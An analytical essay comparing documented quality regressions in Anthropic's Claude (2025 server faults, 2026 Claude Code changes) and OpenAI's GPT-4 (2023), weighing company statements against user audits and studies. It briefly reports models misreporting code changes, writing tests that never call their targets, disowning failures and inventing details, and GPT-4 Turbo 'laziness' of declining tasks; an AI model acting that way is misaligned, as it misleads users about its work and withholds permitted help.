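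The notice did not mention Sonnet 4, although that model was still producing stray characters and its misrouting problem got much worse the same day. A Sonnet 4 user who read the notice could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic knew of no problems with the model.

On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had fixed two more bugs, without describing either. In the Hacker News thread *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), one commenter summed up the notice as "It's a bug, we fixed it !" Another wondered how a company could measure whether it had fixed something as vague as degraded quality. The same day, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a post on the programmer's blog I Like Kill Nerds, demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days later, the postmortem gave the percentages and most of the dates.

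| Statement | Models | Cause | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 29 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 | A rollout of the inference stack | "Some requests" to Opus 4.1, August 25–28 |
| September 9 | Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 | Two bugs, not described | "A small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, August 5 to September 4; "some" Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests, August 26 to September 5 |
| September 12 | Opus 3 added to the second bug | Root causes found but not yet published | No figures |
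| September 17 | All five | Misrouting, a faulty configuration and a compiler bug | Misrouting 0.8%, rising to 16%; no figures for the other two |

The later statements mostly made the problem look larger. "A small percentage" fairly describes 0.8% but not 16%, although the September 9 notice did disclose that the impact had grown from August 29. That notice also described the misrouting as over by September 4 and the incident as resolved. According to the postmortem, however, Anthropic began deploying the fix on September 4, and some requests on Vertex AI were still going to the wrong servers in mid-September.

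In its September 9 notice, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the second bug. In the later postmortem, it said only that the compiler bug may have affected Sonnet 4, because its engineers could not reproduce the bug there. Anthropic may have confused the compiler bug in the earlier notice with the stray characters, which Sonnet 4 was certainly producing at the time.

A smaller discrepancy concerns Opus 4. According to the postmortem, Opus 4 stopped producing stray characters on August 28, but on the afternoon of August 29 Anthropic was still "in the process of rolling it back". If both statements refer to the same fault, as the dates suggest, the postmortem's date is at least a day too early.

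The biggest gap in the postmortem concerns Opus 4.1. Anthropic was still investigating complaints about the model on September 9, but the only Opus 4.1 fault in the postmortem is the one from August 25 to 28, which Anthropic had already disclosed and fixed. The blog I Like Kill Nerds describes Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after about 2,000 words. Unless that happened during those few days, none of the three faults explains it.

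Anthropic's postmortem attributes the problems that users reported to "infrastructure bugs alone", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Anthropic had found three faults that could explain many of the complaints, but it had not traced each complaint to one of them, and some surely came from bad luck or harder tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concluded that the postmortem proved users right. That is true of the general complaint that Claude's answers had got worse, but not of everyone who complained about Opus 4.1 or of those who accused Anthropic of weakening its models on purpose.

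### Why Anthropic took a month to find the faults

The misrouting began on August 5, and Anthropic started to fix it on September 4. The first complaints came in early August, but the company found them hard to tell apart from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic's engineers evaluate a change with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then try it on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. These checks missed the drop in quality that users were describing. Anthropic explained that its tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and correct the line. The task still counts as a pass, though the user has waited longer and perhaps lost some confidence.

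A rough calculation supports this explanation, at least for most of August. Suppose that Claude normally passes 56% of a benchmark's tasks, that each task runs entirely on one server, and that every misrouted task fails. Misrouting 0.8% of tasks would then lower the score by less than half a point. An 80% chance of detecting this drop would require about 190,000 runs before the change and as many after it. At the peak misrouting rate of 16%, the score would drop by nine points, and about 480 runs before and 480 after would be enough.

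But those 480 runs would have had to pass through the same routing software as customers' requests, during the bad hours. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect misrouting, no matter how many runs it includes. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which suggests that it had not been doing so.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic restricts when and how its engineers can look at customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but it often kept the engineers from seeing the bad answers people described. A detailed complaint on Reddit may persuade other users, but it gives an engineer much less to work with than the conversation itself. In the postmortem, Anthropic asks users to send examples through the "/bug" command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down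 button in the apps.

The complaints were also confusing in combination, because three overlapping faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The Decoder collected several complaints from late August that Claude ignored its own plan, misreported the changes it had made to code, and wrote tests that never called the methods they were supposed to test. Anthropic had no good way to match complaints to its recent changes. When complaints surged on August 29, its engineers did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change they had made that day.

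Besides testing in production, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations to distinguish working systems from broken ones, and better tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, objected that Anthropic was simply planning more evaluations. He saw no sign of unit tests, which automatically check that a small piece of code does what it should.

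Hearn had a point about the compiler bug. The most probable token should never disappear, and because that rule is exact, checking it takes no statistics. Anthropic had already seen the rule broken in December 2024, which was a good reason to add a permanent test for it. A simple test could still have missed the later bug, which appeared only at certain batch sizes and could vanish under debugging tools. Unit tests can miss other bugs too. Anthropic later reported that one in Claude Code had passed unit tests and several code reviews.

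### The denial, and what outsiders could check

Many users suspected that Anthropic was degrading Claude to save money or computing power, and they had some grounds for this. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged on LinkedIn that the company had struggled with capacity through much of July and August. I Like Kill Nerds pointed out that the complaints overlapped with new usage limits for Claude Code, which began on August 28. The load-balancing change that greatly worsened the misrouting came one day later.

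Anthropic's denials became firmer over time. In its August 29 notice, the company acknowledged that it often makes changes to improve "efficiency and throughput", intending to keep quality the same. On September 9 it wrote that it never "intentionally" degrades quality because of demand. In the postmortem it left out "intentionally" and wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

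Taken literally, the last version is hard to reconcile with the rest of the postmortem. Load balancing exists to manage server load, and a change to it sent up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that gave worse answers. The stray characters came from an optimisation for speed, and approximate top-k was also used for speed. Anthropic evidently meant that it has no policy of lowering quality when demand is high. Its account is consistent with that, but also shows that efforts to run Claude more cheaply and quickly can lower its quality by accident.

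Outsiders could check some of this. Customers who had kept their logs could search them for Thai or Chinese characters and compare the dates. A company that used Claude through both Vertex AI and Anthropic's API could see whether its results differed. The compiler bug was the easiest to check, because Anthropic published code snippets and sent a short program that reproduced the bug to engineers outside Anthropic who were responsible for the TPU compiler.

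Outsiders could not check the traffic figures, because only Anthropic has the routing records behind the 0.8%, the 16% and the 30%. Anthropic also did not publish any measurement of how much worse the answers were. If it had published scores for the long-context servers and the correct servers on ordinary short tasks, readers could have judged whether the misrouting was serious enough to explain what people had described. Kellogg appreciated the details but called them "the minimum level of transparency".

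Outsiders guessed at the causes before the postmortem came out. In the Hacker News discussion of September 9, one person suspected floating-point arithmetic, which was close to the precision mismatch behind the compiler bug. Another mentioned in passing that requests might be going to the wrong model, which was close to the misrouting. Others blamed quantization, or a faulty shortcut for generating text faster, or a deliberate decision to weaken Claude because it had become too popular. They could not have determined from outside which guess was right.

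## Changes to the product around the model: Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of Claude Code began complaining again in March 2026, six months after Anthropic had repaired the faults in its servers. On April 23, Anthropic reported that the trouble this time came from Claude Code itself. The company said it had lowered a default setting, introduced a bug and added word limits to the system prompt, and that the API was unaffected. Three weeks before that report, a customer had posted a statistical audit of thousands of Claude Code sessions. The audit and Anthropic's explanation overlap less than one might expect.

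### Laurenzo's audit

The customer was Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. On April 2 she used a pseudonymous account to file a complaint on GitHub, the website where Anthropic collects bug reports for Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects the account to her through a LinkedIn post.

The data came from Ben Vanik, who works with her on open-source compilers. He also posted the text, as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Vanik had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse his session logs and write the audit, which ends with a plea from Claude to get back its ability to think. Most of the counts are simple enough for other users to repeat on their own logs, so the people on Hacker News who dismissed the whole thing as machine-written nonsense went too far. However, a few of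 the figures conflict with one another.

Claude Code saves each session on the user's computer. The log includes every tool call, which is a request from the model to read a file, edit one or run a command. The audit covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. Its main finding is that Claude read far fewer files before changing one:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
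|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 – 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

A model that edits a file without reading it can easily break the surrounding code. Vanik describes Claude inserting new declarations between a function and the comment that explained it.

About two-thirds of the decline in the weekly ratio of reads to edits happened before March. The ratio fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 3.2 in the week of February 23, and to 1.6 by the week of March 30.

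But Vanik's work was changing too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and different work may need a different amount of reading. The baseline is also small. The 72 edits to unread files in the first period were 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits in two weeks, compared with about 14,400 in the next 23 days by the same calculation.

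The interruptions are harder to explain away. Vanik made more than six times as many per tool call, even though someone who supervises ten sessions has less attention for each and would probably interrupt less often.

Other parts of the audit are weaker. Vanik wrote a script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" and makes Claude keep working. It fired 173 times from March 8 and never before that date. But he wrote it in response to this behaviour, so the earlier count of zero means little unless he also ran the script over his older logs. The audit itself records that he had to correct Claude for disowning a failure six times before March 8 and 13 times afterwards.

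The audit's cost figures are probably wrong. According to the audit, API requests rose 80-fold from February to March, partly because a degraded Claude kept having to redo its work. But the audit's percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12, while its cost table has fewer than 1,600 API requests for January and February together. Claude Code normally sends a new request after each tool call or small batch of them, so many of the early records must be missing, which would exaggerate the rise.

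### Estimating how much Claude was thinking

The audit attributes these changes to a drop in the amount of thinking, the text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. The drop was difficult to measure because Anthropic had begun to hide Claude's thinking. All of the thinking was visible in the logs until March 4, less than half by March 8, and none from March 12. Of the 17,871 blocks of thinking in the logs, 10,725 had no readable text.

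Each block still carried a signature, a string of characters that Claude Code stores alongside the thinking. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The audit therefore used the signature to estimate how long the hidden text was:

| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block |
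|---|---|
| January 30 – February 8 | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| March 1 – 5 | 560 |
| From March 12 | 600 |

The method could be calibrated only on blocks with visible text. If Anthropic changed the signatures when it hid the thinking, the later estimates could be wrong, and no outsider could tell.

But this weakness affects only the last row and the days just before it. The estimate fell sharply in February, when the logs still included the text of the thinking, and stayed about the same after the thinking was hidden. This undermines the audit's headline claim that hiding the thinking "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality. If the figures are right, Claude had already been thinking less for several weeks before its thinking was hidden.

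### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on GitHub on April 6 and posted the same answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the thinking changed only the display. Claude Code had been showing summaries of the thinking, and leaving them out made it respond faster. He suspected that Claude had found no thinking in the newer transcripts and wrongly concluded that there had been none.

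Cherny recognised that this doesn't explain the February figures. He named two real changes that would have affected them. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think instead of using a fixed budget. On March 3, it lowered the default reasoning effort to medium, which Cherny called a "sweet spot" for balancing intelligence against delay and cost.

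Anthropic had announced the second change. Users saw a dialog in Claude Code and could opt out, and Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the new default under March 4. The blog post *The Claude Code Nerf* is therefore wrong that none of the changes appeared in any release notes.

The February change matters more for the audit. Its baseline for thinking ends on February 8, the day before Opus 4.6 arrived by Cherny's dates, so the baseline sessions presumably ran on Opus 4.5. The audit doesn't separate its results by model, so some of what it presents as Claude's decline may be the difference between the two models, and Opus 4.6 may have behaved this way from its first day. That could still be a regression for a customer whose product switched models, but it would not mean that Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.6 after releasing it.

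Users disagreed about whether Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5. One person on Hacker News gave both models the same planning task at high effort and found that Opus 4.6 took twice as long and produced an unusable plan. Another thought Opus 4.6 was a huge improvement.

Adaptive thinking can also lower the median without lowering the total. Suppose Claude used to write 2,200 characters of thinking on each of ten steps, and now writes 600 on each of six easy steps and 5,000 on each of four hard ones. The median falls by 73%, about as much as in the audit, but the total rises from 22,000 characters to 23,600. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the model recognises a hard step.

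A user called JamesSwift sent Cherny the identifiers of several poor sessions, and Cherny read five transcripts. Every request in them had used high effort, so the lower default effort setting was not the cause. On the turns where Claude had invented details, such as a software version and part of a code identifier, it had done no thinking. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns", that his team was investigating, and that users could switch the feature off in the meantime. One user reported that this made a huge difference, but JamesSwift tried it and soon sent in more bad sessions.

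A turn without thinking probably leaves no block to measure, in which case the audit would have missed this failure. It may therefore have exaggerated the fall in typical thinking while overlooking the turns where the lack of thinking did the most harm.

Laurenzo and Vanik rejected both of Cherny's explanations. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo replied that no combination of effort settings had removed the bias towards easy fixes. Vanik, who evidently posted as "noxa" in the discussion of Cherny's reply, wrote that he had seen the decline with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off. If both settings applied throughout, neither change explains their results after February.

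Someone also asked Cherny whether he knew of any internal changes that could have caused the regression, and by vibecodehq's account, he confirmed there were none. Anthropic later disclosed that a bug in Claude Code had been deleting the model's earlier reasoning since March 26. Finding the cause took over a week, and the fix came out on April 10, so the search had probably begun before Cherny's first reply, though he may not have known about it.

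### The claim that Anthropic rationed thinking

Vanik's most serious accusation was that Anthropic had made thinking "variable by load" and then hidden the thinking so that nobody would notice. He said thinking had fallen to about a tenth of its former depth, but the fall in his own audit was 73%, which leaves more than a quarter.

The accusation is based on comparing thinking at different hours. After March 8, the estimated median amount of thinking was lowest at 7pm and 9pm Pacific time, when many Americans are online, and higher late at night. The audit reports that the best hour's median signature was 8.8 times as long as the worst hour's, compared with 2.6 times before the thinking disappeared. It presents this as a sign that the system rations thinking when servers are busy.

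The 8.8 ratio depends on a single hour, 1am, for which the audit has only 13 blocks of thinking. The hour with the next highest median, 6am, has 50, while most hours have several hundred. Without those two hours, the longest median signature is 2,616 characters and the shortest is 988, a ratio of 2.6, and the increase in variation disappears.

The broader comparison doesn't support rationing either. From 9am to 5pm, the estimated median was 553 characters before March 8 and 589 after. In the evening and at night, when the theory predicts more thinking, the median fell from 607 to 485. Vanik may also have done different kinds of work at different hours, which alone would change the figures under adaptive thinking.

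Anthropic has not confirmed that how much the model thought depended on load. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) includes a narrower denial, that the changes to default reasoning were unrelated to a shortage of computing power or to Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic was testing. The audit is too weak to show that Anthropic rationed thinking, and outsiders cannot rule it out.

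### The three causes in Anthropic's report

Anthropic attributed the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork:

| Change | Started | Ended, according to the report | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
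| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so the company lowered the default from high to medium. Users then reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more prominent, but most people left it at medium, and the company eventually reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

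On April 7, Anthropic restored high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers, people who pay through the API, and those who use Claude through other companies' cloud services. That day's changelog does not include the Pro and Max plans, which individuals buy for a fixed monthly price. Anthropic announced the change for those subscribers in a later weekly summary, and claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026), an unofficial guide, dates it to April 22. Pro and Max subscribers on the default therefore waited fifteen days longer than the April report implies. The report also describes all three issues as resolved by April 20, in version 2.1.116, one version before these subscribers got high effort back.

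**The reasoning bug.** Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier thinking along with the rest of the conversation, so the reasons for its past decisions remain available. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. When a session has been idle for a while, the cache expires and the whole conversation has to be processed again. To reduce the amount of text to process, Anthropic decided to remove old thinking once from any session idle for more than an hour.

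Instead, Claude Code removed the old thinking on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Suppose Claude has worked out that it must not rename a function because another program depends on it. The user goes to lunch, comes back and asks for a tidier version of the file. Two turns later, Claude no longer has that reasoning and renames the function. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from its current task.

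This matches the complaints of forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools. The deletions also repeatedly invalidated the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast. Vanik's logs are at least consistent with the bug. His interruptions rose from 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls in the middle of March to 11.4 between March 24 and April 1, and the bug was active for most of those nine days.

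Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so for its release on April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the word limits lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

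A drop on one evaluation out of many could be due to chance, though chance is less likely when two models show the same drop. Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or give the number of runs. The instruction came two weeks after Laurenzo's complaint, so it can't explain anything in the complaint.

Anthropic said less about the extent of these problems than it had about the server faults of 2025. It didn't disclose how many sessions the bug affected, or how much worse Claude performed at medium effort or without its earlier reasoning.

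### Why Anthropic's tests and staff missed the problems

Anthropic's tests detected a small loss of intelligence from the lower default. The company accepted this loss in return for speed, but misjudged how much its customers would mind.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of Claude Code. It appeared only after an hour's pause, which an automated test would rarely include. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on the servers and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. If this was the display change that Laurenzo's complaint had blamed, hiding the thinking protected many users from the bug, but Anthropic doesn't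 say whether it was.

Anthropic's employees often used versions of Claude Code built for testing new features, so their experience was a poor guide to what customers experienced. The company has promised that more employees will use the exact public version. It also ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code afterwards. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

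Outside benchmarks did no better at detecting the problems. *The Claude Code Nerf* notes that MarginLab's daily tracker still showed a normal status around the time of Laurenzo's complaint. Benchmark tasks generally run from start to finish without an hour's break, so they would not have triggered the reasoning bug. The tracker also could not have confirmed the effect of the word limits, which lasted four days, because it needs months of results to detect a three-point drop.

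Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but at first could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. The changes reached different users at different times, which made the overall decline look broad and inconsistent. The company now plans to run a wide set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It also plans to test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer and release them gradually.

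### Which claims Anthropic confirmed

Willison concluded from the April report that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". That is right about the complaints in general, and it comes from someone who had doubted the ones about GPT-4. It doesn't settle what Laurenzo and others had specifically claimed:

| Claim | Anthropic's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March and April | Three causes, with dates and fixes | Confirmed |
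| The lower default effort made Claude Code less intelligent | Called the change the wrong tradeoff | Confirmed |
| Claude became forgetful and repetitive | Traced this to the reasoning bug | Confirmed |
| Usage allowances ran out too fast | "We believe" the same bug was responsible | Probable cause given |
| The decline began in February | Cherny named adaptive thinking as a relevant change; the April report starts on March 4 | Not confirmed |
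| Thinking fell by about two-thirds in February | Cherny accepted that adaptive thinking would have affected it, but gave no figure | Partly acknowledged |
| Claude read fewer files before each edit | No comment on the measurement | Not addressed |
| Claude did poorly even at high effort | Cherny found turns with no thinking; the April report doesn't mention them | Acknowledged, cause left open |
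| Hiding the thinking reduced it | A change to the display only | Disputed |
| Anthropic cut thinking according to load | No direct answer; denied that a shortage of computing power was behind the lower default | Not confirmed |

The most important gap is in February. Laurenzo named the February updates in the title of her complaint, and most of the decline in the audit came before March 4. The lower default effort can't explain that part, and it can't explain the rest either if she and Vanik had already set effort to maximum. The word limits came too late. That leaves the reasoning bug, which was active for only the last seven of the audit's 62 days.

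Anthropic therefore confirmed that many Claude Code users had a real problem, but it confirmed very little of the audit that made the problem famous. The best candidate explanation for the February decline is the switch to Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, but the April report doesn't discuss the model switch or adaptive thinking as a cause.

Some reports also involve products that Anthropic did not name. In the Hacker News discussion, one person described the same symptoms with Opus 4.6 in GitHub's Copilot. Another had used an independent harness called Pi since December, with hardly any relevant changes, and said Claude had become unusable within a month. That person concluded that the harness was not to blame. Both accounts are unmeasured impressions, but if they are accurate, a fault in Claude Code can't be the whole explanation.

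### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

This sentence appears in the April report a few lines above Anthropic's admission that it had lowered the default effort on purpose. The sentence again includes the word "intentionally," which the company had left out of its September 2025 denial.

Anthropic can defend the sentence on a narrow reading, in which it made a mistake in adjusting a product setting. The model was the same at every effort level, and anyone could return to high effort with one command. The company had announced the change and described the tradeoff. On March 6, Cherny posted on X that users could choose low effort for speed or high effort for "more intelligence". The change was meant to stop Claude Code from appearing to freeze and to make people's allowances last longer.

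Customers can reasonably read the sentence more broadly. They pay for Claude Code's work, and Anthropic chose a default that its own tests had shown to be less intelligent. It must have expected most people to keep the default, and most did, even after several attempts to draw their attention to it. For those users, a deliberate decision made the answers worse, though also faster.

Both readings fit the facts. Anthropic knowingly made Claude Code less capable by default. The sentence is defensible as a statement about the model, but it is a poor answer to someone who asks whether Anthropic did this.

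It is less clear whether saving money was part of the motive. *The Claude Code Nerf* argues that fixed-price subscriptions make such cuts inevitable, and points out that Vanik paid $400 for usage in March that would have cost $42,121 at Amazon's prices for the same model. List prices are higher than a company's own costs, so Anthropic's loss on him, if any, was smaller than the gap between those figures. Anthropic restored high effort first for customers who pay per token, who bring in more revenue when Claude thinks for longer, and last for fixed-price subscribers, who cost more when it does. That order is consistent with a financial motive, but also with the reason Anthropic gave, which was concern about using up subscribers' allowances.

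### Complaints of dismissal, and the thanks

By the time Anthropic published its report, some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Others told Fortune (2026) or wrote elsewhere that the company's responses had made them feel "gaslit".

They had some reason to. Anthropic closed Laurenzo's complaint as completed, and when a user on Hacker News questioned this, Cherny answered that it looked like "a fairly clear default effort issue". Hours later in the same discussion, he described the turns on which Claude had not thought at all. Someone who read only the GitHub page would have thought the problem was a setting.

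Anthropic was still giving this answer after it knew about the reasoning bug. It fixed the bug on April 10, but that day's long changelog doesn't include the fix. When Axios asked about the complaints for an article published on April 16, Anthropic pointed to Cherny's March 6 post about effort levels. Users who had lost work to the bug first learned of it on April 23.

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage allowance and, in the April report, thanked the people whose examples had made the fixes possible. They had sent them through Claude Code's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". JamesSwift's sessions show why such examples help. Within a few hours, Cherny could check the effort setting on each request, rule out his first explanation and find the turns where thinking was missing. The audit contained far more data, but an engineer could not tell from its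 averages where Claude had gone wrong.

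## Changes to the model itself: GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

Anthropic traced its two best-documented regressions to servers and software around Claude, but the main disputes about OpenAI's ChatGPT concern the model itself. OpenAI denied in July 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse, gave a vague acknowledgement that December, and in April 2025 withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it.

### The denial of July 2023

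OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On June 3, a user on its developer forum compared using the model to driving a Ferrari that had turned into "a beaten up old pickup", as quoted by Futurism. Over the next few weeks, other users described weaker reasoning and worse results overall, and VentureBeat reports that some suspected a change to the training or the infrastructure.

Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, answered on Twitter on July 13, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." According to Business Insider, he added that each new version was smarter than the last and guessed that people notice more problems when they use a model more heavily. He also asked for examples. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*, one user sent a question that GPT-4 got right only on the second attempt, and Welinder called that a bug.

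Welinder did not deny that GPT-4 had changed. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a new version on June 13 and called it the first update to the model. API requests for plain "gpt-4" switched to it automatically on June 27. The Ferrari complaint came ten days before the first announced update, so Welinder's explanation may well apply to it. But the announcement covers only the API, and OpenAI may have changed the model in ChatGPT on other dates.

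### What the March and June versions did differently

Six days after Welinder's post, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June versions. Narayanan and Kapoor soon objected that the paper's arithmetic test used only prime numbers. The October revision added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June.

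This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had found both versions mostly guessing. The difference probably lies in the composites. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, which rules out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model that rejected only those numbers and called everything else prime would score

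(500 + 0.67 × 500) / 1,000 ≈ 84%

which is what the March version scored. It sometimes did more than glance at the last digit. In one transcript it divided 3,529 by every prime from 3 to 59 and wrote down each result. In another it decided that 3 does not divide 4,323, which is 3 × 1,441.

The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The June version of GPT-4 gave only an answer, without the steps, and classified numbers as composite about 99% of the time. Its replies averaged four characters, down from 638.

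A second test is more informative because a model can't get half the answers right by always giving the same answer. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lay in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1 + 0 = 1.

| Prompt | March version | June version |
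|---|---|---|
| Work step by step | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct |
| Give only the answer | 27.0% correct | 32.0% correct |

Without any working, the two versions did about equally well. The June version lost its advantage on the first prompt because it had stopped doing the working, even when told to. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but not its ability. In a summary that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that users needed "slightly different prompts" to get the old ability back. But their July article gives no such prompt for these problems, and they had themselves confirmed that the usual instruction no longer worked.

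The programming result depends even more on how the customer used the model. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems to LeetCode, a practice site that runs submitted code. The share that passed fell from 52% for the earlier version to 10% for the June version, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that LeetCode could not run. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized the first version of the study for not checking whether the code inside the marks was correct. The revised study did check, and with the extra text removed, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70%. Fifty problems are too few to establish an improvement, but the result is strong evidence against a large decline. A person reading the answers in a chat window would hardly have noticed the marks, but a company whose software ran the code automatically would have seen most of it fail.

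Some of the study's largest score changes reflect equally small changes in behaviour. GPT-4 fell from 99.5% to 0.5% on one test of following instructions. The June version still put its answer in square brackets as requested, but it capitalised the first letter. Other changes were harder to work around. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of a set of opinion-poll questions in March but 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. It improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on a test that required it to search Wikipedia through another program, because the March version had kept breaking that program's format.

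The users were partly right, because OpenAI had replaced the model and some prompts that worked in March failed badly in June. The study doesn't establish that GPT-4 had become less capable overall, and it can't explain complaints from before the June version existed. It also doesn't support the rumour that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save computing power, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting this.

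On July 20, a week after Welinder's post, OpenAI added a note to the June announcement saying that most of its measurements had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It also agreed to keep the March version available in the API until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned. Welinder's statement is consistent with the note if he meant "smarter" on average, but a customer who read only his post would not have known that performance on some tasks might have gotten worse. OpenAI acknowledged in the note that an update can cause regressions, but it did not confirm any of the regressions users had reported.

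### "We've heard all your feedback about GPT4 getting lazier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in early November 2023 at a third of GPT-4's price for input and half its price for output. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?* that by the end of the month, professionals were complaining that OpenAI's best models refused some requests or told users how to do the work themselves. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School tested ChatGPT informally and thought the complaints might be true. He found that it could still do the tasks but prompted him to do them.

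On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the feedback, had not updated the model since November 11, and was looking into a fix. It said that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional" and that model behaviour can be unpredictable.

One person asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it. OpenAI clarified, in a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, that the model had not "somehow changed itself". It suggested that the answers to only some prompts might have got worse, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. The November 11 date rules out an update to the model between then and December 8, but the answers could have got worse on November 11 itself, or when GPT-4 Turbo arrived a few days earlier, and gone unnoticed at first. OpenAI didn't say what it had changed on November 11.

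In further posts, OpenAI described training as an "artisanal multi-person effort". It said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style, test scores and how often they refuse requests, according to CIO Dive. A new version could therefore turn out lazier by accident, though OpenAI didn't say that this had happened.

Journalists disagreed about how much OpenAI had conceded. TechRadar ran the headline *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT has been getting ‘lazier’*, while Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported only that the company had acknowledged the complaints. Semafor's account was closer to what OpenAI had said. The company accepted that people were unhappy and that some prompts "may be degraded", and it promised to look for a fix, but it gave no measurement, cause or number of affected users.

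With so little information, people came up with their own explanations. Rob Lynch, a product manager, found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote slightly longer answers when told it was May than when told it was December, and some users concluded that the model had learned to do less work before the holidays. Others had trouble reproducing the result, and Zaharia thought the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

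OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (January 25, 2024) announced a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI said the new preview completed tasks such as writing code "more thoroughly" than the November preview and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", in which the model leaves a task unfinished. OpenAI thus admitted more than it had in its December posts, because it accepted that the November preview had this fault. But it still had not said whether the June version of GPT-4 finished such tasks more often than the November preview, so it had not confirmed a regression.

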